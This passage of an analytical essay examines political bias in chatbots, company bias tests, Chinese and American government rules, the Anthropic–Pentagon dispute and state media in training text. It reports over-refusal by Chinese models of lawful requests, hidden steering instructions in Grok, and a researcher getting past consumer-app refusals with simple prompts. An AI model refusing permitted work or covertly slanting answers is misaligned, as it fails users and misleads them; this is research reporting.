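The percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 questions, so one answer may move a score by three points, and a limit of 30 words leaves little room for a second side. Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced, which is generous to Grok, because it gave both sides less often than Claude or Arya did. Grok came out near the middle because some of its one-sided answers leaned left and others leaned right. On transgender rights it gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's, and The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on that topic. This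 seems plausible given the events of 2025, though the answers alone can't establish it.

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its model Arya as built on Christian values and conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their output. The same explanation might apply to Arya, since the public text collections that Ceron and colleagues examined all leaned left.

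Then, in October 2026, Grok appeared strongly Republican. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections, and told them to give one name without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones, so neither was simply picking the likely winner.

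These results need not contradict the Post's. The researchers tested a newer version of Grok, asked about candidates rather than policies, and let the models search the web. Grok's searches returned posts from X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also noticed that some requests to Grok carried extra instructions that they could not see.

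Much of Grok's preference for Republicans therefore seems to depend on what it looks up and how it uses the results. Somebody at SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now called, may have set this up deliberately, or it may be an unintended result of training. The company did not respond to TechCrunch, which first reported the study, before the article was published.

OpenAI responded that Convovo had used the API with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. That is a fair point about ordinary use, but Parikh later got past the refusals in both companies' consumer apps with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched the earlier ones (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). OpenAI seems to have taught its app not to state a preference that the underlying model still had. Few voters may be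 affected so far, because only 8% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for election information.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic say they want their models to have no political leaning. Under the principle "Seeking the Truth Together" in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to keeping ChatGPT objective by default and the user in control. Users can adjust ChatGPT's tone and add their own instructions. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI says these settings change how ChatGPT communicates the facts but not the facts themselves.

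Anthropic set out its standards for Claude in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually be able to make it in terms that the viewpoint's supporters would accept. Anthropic puts these standards in the system prompt. Since early 2024 it has also trained its models to match written descriptions of character. One of these describes a Claude that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal.

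Under another of these descriptions, Claude should respect traditional values and institutions "alongside more progressive viewpoints". This is a mild political position, and a revolutionary who wants to abolish those institutions, or a believer who thinks progressive views are sinful, would not call it neutral. It is also only a default. Businesses that use Claude through the API may configure the model to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

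Standards like these are hardest to apply when the company has a stake in the dispute. In the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted in August 2026, Anthropic told Claude about export controls and a suspension that had happened after its training. Claude was to treat the controls like any other political topic, giving a fair account without personal opinions, and to suggest Anthropic's website if it could not search for newer information. A user who followed that suggestion would get the account of one party to the dispute, even if Claude's wording was neutral.

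### How OpenAI tests for bias

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which describes a test of about 500 prompts. The prompts cover 100 topics, each with a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the charged conservative question includes the phrase "our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one includes "racist border militarization".

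A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully without being asked to
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Among older models, GPT-4o's worst bias score was 0.107 and o3's was 0.138. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and more on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

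Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias. The five faults serve as a working definition, but most of them concern how the model behaves toward users, and none distinguishes left-wing opinions from right-wing ones. A model that volunteered a socialist opinion on every topic could therefore score the same as one that alternated between socialist and conservative opinions. The mild liberal and conservative questions also don't match. On immigration, the liberal one asks why conservatives oppose migrants, while the conservative one asks what an open border costs.

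OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that the figure is low partly because people seldom ask about politics. If one answer in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold. The test also excludes answers that rely on web search, which seems to be the source of Grok's choice of candidates.

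### Testing with mirrored requests

Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to opposite requests. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, which combine 150 American political topics with nine kinds of task, such as essays, stories, jokes and requests for an opinion. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of a pair in which the first prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and the second asks it to argue that the act weakens healthcare. The act, which Democrats passed in 2010, extended health insurance.

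In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the two answers in each pair and grades them as first better, second better or similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader assigns "similarly helpful" a probability above one half, and a model's score is the share of pairs that pass. The scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

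If a model defends the act in three paragraphs with evidence but criticises it in a few bullet points, the test detects the difference. It would probably also detect a refusal to criticise the act. These are real faults, and a user who only asks for one side couldn't notice them.

The test could miss several other faults. A model might write two equally good essays and still favour the act whenever someone asks what it thinks. The set includes requests for opinions, but the grader may rate a "yes" to keeping the act and a "no" to repealing it as equally helpful. Anthropic reports separately how often answers include caveats or opposing views, but it averages the results for both answers in each pair. A model that added caveats to every attack on the act and to no defence of it could therefore get the same figure as one that added them to half of each.

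The pair also leaves out people who, unlike Republicans, dislike the act because they want the government to insure everyone directly. And it rewards equal persuasiveness even if the evidence is unequal. Anthropic's instructions to the grader list accuracy as a criterion for comparing explanations, but list only evidence and persuasiveness for comparing arguments. If the better studies supported one side, an honest model might write a weaker essay for the other and fail.

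These gaps help to explain how Grok 4 could score 96%, with its system prompt included, a few months after the New York Times had found that Grok's prompts were pushing its answers to the right. Like a barrister, a model can argue either side of a case well and still favour one side in its own answers.

### Companies as their own examiners

Both companies used their own models as graders, and Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness but tested GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. This may have lowered GPT-5's score by a few points, though Gemini scored highest without one. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and has published its prompts so that others can repeat the test.

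Anthropic also checked the grader against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Most pairs pass, however, so much of the models' agreement could arise by chance. Anthropic reports that their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together, the 92% and the kappa imply that graders passing pairs at random, at the same rates as the two models, would have agreed about 82% of the time.

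The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair that Claude failed because one answer merely called the issue complex instead of doing what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore partly reflects Anthropic's view of what a helpful answer is. Both grading standards are reasonable, but they lead companies to train their models differently.

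The Washington Post's results are a rough outside check on Anthropic's scores, and they are less favorable to Claude. Gemini did well on both tests. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and never gave only right-leaning ones. An Anthropic spokesman told the paper that the company tests extensively for bias before every launch. The results suggest that a model can treat mirrored requests alike and still lean when it answers in its own voice. They don't show that Anthropic's scores were wrong, because the Post tested newer models with different questions.

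### What users notice

Another check is to ask the people who read the answers, as Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors did in a study that Harrison (2025) reports. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant when popular models discussed contentious topics. The researchers could also prompt many of the models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

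People judge balance from their own political position, so a perceived slant is not quite the same as a measured one. But Democrats as well as Republicans saw a leftward slant, which makes the perception harder to attribute to Republicans' own politics. The effect of the prompts suggests that companies could reduce the slant with little effort, although users may also trust an answer because it is bland.

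The slant may affect even people who notice it. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington describes experiments in which people talked to biased models. After a few exchanges, they were more likely to repeat the model's bias, regardless of their party. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, reproduces her comments in *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*.

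### Is neutrality itself a political position?

Buyl and colleagues doubt that the ideological neutrality companies are aiming for exists. In the preprint of their study, they cite philosophers who regard the idea as ill-posed and possibly harmful. They rely especially on Chantal Mouffe, a political theorist who argues for "agonistic pluralism", a democracy in which rival viewpoints compete openly instead of looking for neutral ground. For this reason, they refused to rank models as more or less biased.

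The companies' tests give some support to the view that neutrality is itself a political position. OpenAI drew many of its topics from the platforms of the major American parties, and Anthropic drew its topics from American political debate. Calling a model neutral because it is fair between those two parties assumes that the dispute is between them. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* asks whether a model that scored in the exact middle of a political compass would be neutral or biased towards centrism. Hall, quoted in The Western Journal, argues that most political questions have no known right answer, so answering them takes values as well as facts.

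Anthropic concedes much of this. It writes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it, and that every model would fail a strict enough test. It defends its own test as a compromise that is demanding enough to detect real bias. Anthropic's position seems stronger on the practical question. On the Post's questions, Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time and GPT-5.5 17%, and a user who wants to hear both sides has good reason to care about that difference even if perfect neutrality is impossible. Buyl and colleagues are still right that somebody had to decide what the two sides were.

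Mouffe's alternative would be a market of chatbots with open political loyalties, like those of newspapers. Arya is an early attempt, but its answers contradicted its political label more often than they supported it. Users would also need to know each chatbot's loyalties. Newspapers print editorials that anyone can compare, while most AI companies keep the equivalent instructions private. In April 2026, less than a year after xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompts, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

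## Can governments set a model's politics?

A company can change its model's answers by editing a page of instructions, as xAI did with Grok. A government usually has to work through the company. It can pass laws about what a model may say, which China relies on heavily, or attach conditions when it buys a model, as the United States has done since 2025. A government can also shape the text that models learn from, without any contact with the company. Any state that controls its newspapers may be influencing models this way, perhaps without meaning to.

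### China's rules and how providers are tested

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. The list is too vague to settle how a model should answer any particular question. The bans that follow it are more definite, and cover content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.

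An earlier version, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, required generated content itself to "reflect" socialist values. The final wording seems a little less strict, since a soup recipe doesn't violate those values but can hardly reflect them.

In China, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment and register its algorithm. A provider that later finds illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and what rules the raters followed, which is more than outsiders can learn about most commercial models. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

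*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the details of the tests. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks, the first eight under the heading of violating core socialist values. Some of these eight are political, such as inciting separatism, while others, such as obscenity, would concern regulators in any country. The table shows what a provider has to achieve. The pass marks for refusals, each measured on a sample of 300 questions, come from Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor's website.

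| What the provider tests | Size of the question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | At least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The questions in the last row have to cover subjects including China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by training its model to refuse everything about China. The model has to discuss these subjects without saying anything on the list of risks, which is harder and probably pushes its answers towards the official account.

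The standard also covers training. Before collecting text from a source, a provider must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Raters must be trained in the relevant laws and pass an assessment. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely.

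### Do the rules explain the refusals?

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2). Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects that Chinese censors had removed from social media or blocked on Wikipedia. Pan and Xu generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

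When questioned in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The difference in accuracy was less consistent. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8.3%, were within that range. BaiChuan's rate may be this low because it refused most questions and so had fewer chances to get one wrong.

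One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu count an answer like this as a sign of censorship, though they accept that a model could also give a false answer because it lacks the information.

The researchers then tried to find out whether the refusals came from regulation or from training on censored Chinese text. If the training text were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the American ones when questioned in English. They refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

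The gap between the two groups narrowed a good deal on the 30 least sensitive of the 145 questions. This is decent evidence against the idea that Chinese models are just less capable or built for customers with different tastes. It is weaker evidence against the influence of training text, because Pan and Xu chose these topics partly by checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about them. Chinese text about them was therefore available to learn from, so refusals would be rarer on these topics even if missing text were the cause.

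ChatGLM's low refusal rate fits the regulatory explanation, since its developers released that version before the 2023 rules took effect. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain the difference. They also say their study can't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

The wording of a refusal can suggest whether a developer trained the model to refuse. ChatGLM sometimes replied with an apology, stating that as an AI assistant it could provide only objective information. A model with no training data about a dissident would be more likely to reply that it didn't know or to make something up, so ChatGLM's developer seems to have trained it to give this apology. However, Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know", so some of the refusals they counted may reflect missing training data. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk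 About* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about political figures, also found that some apparent refusals came from models that didn't recognise the person.

More recent work makes the influence of censorship rules look more likely. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese models were much more likely to refuse requests to help mobilise people than requests to express a political position. This was true even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. A lack of text about protests would hardly explain refusals to help with a pro-government rally. Such refusals fit better with China's approach to censorship, since its human censors have long worried more about gatherings than complaints, and the 2023 rules single out services with a "capacity for social mobilization".

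The models also refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to bring people together, even though three of them, in a separate test, correctly recognised 95.2% of the time that such criticism had little potential to do so. A company that fears the regulator has an obvious reason to train its model this way, despite the 5% limit on unnecessary refusals.

### What the law can reach

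A provider can also meet a government's demands without changing the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with harmless political requests and with requests critical of China. Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often with the critical requests, partly because its provider, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before they reached the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the critical ones. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

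When someone downloads a model and runs it on another computer, the provider's filter no longer applies, but any refusals the model learned in training remain. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies that build on Chinese models could pass Chinese censorship on to their own customers. Chinese law can therefore affect users in countries where it has no force, although people who run a model themselves can also retrain it.

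The law seems much better at stopping models from answering than at giving them all the same opinions. Of the four Chinese model families that Bladon and Bent tested, only Alibaba's Qwen clearly favoured China, though the models may well agree more on the most sensitive subjects.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but on 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and not to distort their answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The only dogma it names is diversity,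 equity and inclusion (DEI), which the order defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

Developers are also barred from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Much of the leftward lean in today's models seems to be unintended, so the ban would not cover it, and a vendor could truthfully deny having built it in. The agency would then have to rely on the broader demand for neutrality.

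The White House budget office issued guidance in memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its limits, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, including information about post-training, system prompts and tests for bias. Vendors could offer tests like those OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own models. They don't have to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

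The buying agency judges whether a model is neutral, and the guidance sets no numerical pass mark. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. This system is far lighter than China's, and a company that refuses the terms can still sell to everyone else. But it is also less predictable, because an American vendor has to guess whether an official will regard a paragraph on systemic racism as research or dogma, while a Chinese provider knows roughly how many questions its model may get wrong.

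Purchasing rules directly affect only the models that agencies buy. A vendor could write a special system prompt for the government and leave its public model unchanged, much as xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without its editorial instructions. If separate versions cost too much to maintain, the vendor could apply the government's preferences to its public model too. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the rules caused that change or the company wanted it anyway.

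### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US government used its purchasing power in a dispute over what the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, could use Claude for. The dispute had nothing to do with the opinions a model states.

Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the department and was the first company to put a frontier model on its classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department demanded permission for "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

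The department said it feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it failed at national security tasks the department considered necessary and covered by its contract. An army can't plan an operation around a tool whose supplier may decide the operation is wrong. Anthropic argued that it had stated its limits openly, as a term of business, and that the government was punishing it for criticism.

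On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. His department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

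The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under the narrower of the two laws, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government.

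On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation two to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to meet that test. They had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. They also rejected the retaliation claim because they thought the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, had led to the ban. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's view of the government's motives.

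Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts, in line with the words around it, such as "sabotage". Lawyers writing in the National Law Review also see a problem with the majority's broader reading, under which any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might count as a supply chain risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny). A week later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations backed the request, arguing that the department had decided first and found its reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the administration replied that the case raised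 no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the department could keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law, but Judge Lin's ruling against the other designation remained in effect.

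The ban stopped the department from using Claude but did not make Anthropic give up its two limits. The company could afford to refuse, since its reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the exclusion and the ruling left other federal agencies free to buy from it. A firm that sells mostly to the armed forces, or a laboratory that depends on military research grants, would find it much harder to refuse. The ban also had a downside for the Pentagon, which, as the former officials pointed out, was still interested in Claude Mythos for its cybersecurity abilities.

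### Text that governments write

A government can influence a foreign company's model by publishing a great deal of text, without passing a law or signing a contract. In *State media control influences large language models*, Hannah Waight and colleagues traced how this might happen through six linked studies. They began with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then looked for long sequences of words that these articles shared with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models.

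About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other people had copied the text elsewhere. A developer that only blocked official websites would therefore miss most of the matching documents.

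Commercial companies don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorized phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and asked it to continue. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from CulturaX. The state-coordinated phrases were probably in their training text.

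Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, whose original training data included little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents. The first set contained the government's scripted news, the second contained unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates, and the third was a random sample of other Chinese web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

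This is good evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, and that it does so more than other Chinese text. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models. The state's articles were concentrated near the end of training, whereas in commercial training they are scattered among an enormous amount of other text and followed by far more post-training.

For commercial models, the researchers compared answers to the same question in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language, without knowing which had been written in Chinese. On questions about Chinese politics, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the figure was about 50%, which is what guessing would produce. But the test shows only which answer was more favourable, so both could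 be highly critical.

The pattern was stronger in the more capable models. With another model as the judge, the Chinese answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users.

Ordinary Chinese writers may simply think better of their government than English-speaking writers do. Partly for this reason, the last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. It tested GPT and Claude models with questions about each country's government in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In countries with the freest press, the local-language answers differed little from the English ones or were slightly more critical.

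This is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, and state media are only one possible cause. People who live under a harsh government may avoid criticising it online, which would bias the training text in the government's favour even if the state published nothing. That bias would still be an effect of state power, but filtering out official articles wouldn't remove it.

Languages with little text on the web are probably the most exposed to government influence. State media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which gathered 118 million state media articles. Most Uyghur speakers live in Xinjiang, in western China, where the government has detained large numbers of them. A Uyghur speaker who asks a foreign chatbot about the detentions in her own language may get an answer shaped by that government's media.

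Developers can resist a government's influence on their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filter Russian-language text by topic to remove state propaganda. They argue that Russian law has suppressed other views on those topics, so the text doesn't reflect what Russians would freely write. They also cite the European Union's ban on distributing content from several Russian state outlets. Their reasons are good, but the filter also lets European governments' decisions shape the training data.

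Publishing text is an imprecise way to influence a model. A government can't know which of its articles a company will use, or whether post-training will undo their effect, and the influence is mostly confined to one language and those that share some of its script. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been largely unintended. That might change once governments realise that the articles they print for their own citizens also reach foreign chatbots.

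### Elected authority or enforced orthodoxy

If governments don't set a model's politics, companies do, and voters can't remove Elon Musk from xAI. A legislature can debate a rule in public, a court can review it, and a later majority can repeal it. This accountability is also the best argument for the Pentagon's side of its dispute with Anthropic. In a democracy, elected politicians should decide which surveillance and weapons are lawful, and a supplier that builds its own limits into the product takes part of that decision away from them.

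The argument depends on the elections and courts behind it. China's rulers face no competitive national elections, so the argument doesn't support their rules. An elected president issued the American order, but Congress never voted on whether systemic racism is a dogma, and the next president could name a different dogma by signing another order. Many political questions are about the government, and the officials who judge a model's neutrality work for it. As the former officials argued in the Anthropic case, any later administration can use a power to exclude suppliers against any company that falls out of favour.

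Censorship is also harder to notice in a chatbot than in a bookshop. Pan and Xu point out that a model usually gives some reply, perhaps an apology or a wrong answer, so a user may not realise anything is missing. Companies that fear punishment censor more than anyone asked them to. When the researchers asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

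These objections are strong against rules about which answers a model may give, but much weaker against rules that make companies reveal their system prompts, training methods and test results. The American guidance contains both kinds of rule. A government that required only disclosure would still exercise elected authority over private firms, but no official would have to decide what counts as dogma.

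## Do the institutions that pay for AI shape it?

Governments, companies, investors and donors all pay for AI, and the critics of the Singularity movement assumed that people like Peter Thiel got something for their money. Funding can affect AI in four ways. It can determine which problems researchers study. It can also determine who does the research, since a laboratory must be able to buy computing power to train a large model. A funder can use a contract to set conditions on how a company uses or releases a system. Finally, a funder could get a finished model to answer political questions differently. The first three can shift power without changing a model's answers about taxes or abortion, and there is far more evidence for them than for the fourth.

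### What researchers say they value

Researchers reveal some of their priorities when they explain why a paper deserves attention. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through every sentence of the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, more than 3,500 in total, and noted each quality presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and added new values as they found them.

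The study identified 59 values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent of the papers did not mention any need in society, and 98% did not mention possible harm, even though some dealt with face-swapping or identifying people in images.

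Two people independently coded 40% of the papers. They agreed on 87% of their decisions about values, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.45). They agreed more closely on whether a paper discussed harm (0.79) and on how the values ranked.

Birhane and colleagues argue that these values favour whoever is already powerful. Their best example is efficiency, which the papers mostly treated as a way to train bigger models on more data. None presented evidence that it would help people with few resources. This describes the papers fairly, though an efficient method may still let a student run a model on an old laptop.

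The study also found that the share of papers with a corporate author or corporate funding rose from 45% in 2008–09 to 79% in 2018–19, and the share with ties to the largest technology companies rose from 21% to 66%. But academics apparently valued performance before corporate ties became this common. More than half of the earlier papers had no corporate tie, and only four papers in the entire sample failed to praise performance. If the sample was split about evenly between the two periods, at least 20 or so of the earlier papers praised performance without a corporate tie.

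A better test would compare the values in company-funded papers with those in other papers from the same year and subfield. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists a comparison of values with funding sources as future work.

### Cameras that look at people

Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, offers a more concrete case, because patents record some of what companies hoped to do with the research. For *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), a preprint of a study that Nature published in 2025, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. The technology extracted data about people in 90% of these documents,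 and specifically targeted bodies or body parts, such as faces, in 68%. Only 1% dealt solely with something other than humans. The press summary of the journal version, Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), gives separate figures of 90% for papers and 86% for patents.

For the full collection, they used a computer search that counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms. From the 1990s to the 2010s, the number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, and their share of all papers cited by any patent rose from 50% to 79%.

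A single word is enough to count a patent as related to surveillance, so a patent for a parking sensor could qualify by listing "surveillance" among ten possible uses. A patent can also cite a paper without depending on it. The definition of surveillance is broad too, covering any gathering of data that somebody could connect to a person, which would include a driverless car detecting pedestrians to avoid hitting them. The rise over time is harder to dismiss, although it could reflect patent lawyers using the word more often.

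The study by Kalluri and colleagues is of limited use as evidence about funders because it found the same pattern nearly everywhere. In almost every university, company and country that produced computer-vision papers leading to patents, most of those papers fed into surveillance patents. If one funder were shaping the field, the researchers it supported should differ from the rest. A uniform pattern fits better with a large market for surveillance, or with the field's military origins, which all of these institutions share. It could also mean that several funders wanted much the same thing.

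Counts like these also miss unpublished work. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* points out that the research literature excludes classified work and unpublished industry research, where a military or commercial sponsor probably has the most influence.

### What the American military paid for

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the US Defense Department, paid for much of the early work on AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In the 1960s its managers mostly chose researchers they trusted and let them pick the problems, so military money could support years of work on programs that played chess or stacked toy blocks.

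In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. ARPA then moved towards projects with definite goals and deadlines, and during the 1970s several laboratories lost funding for open-ended work. A dated rule followed by a change in funding is much better evidence of influence than a list of grants. The amendment may not explain all of the change, though, because disappointing results in speech recognition and machine translation had also made sponsors impatient.

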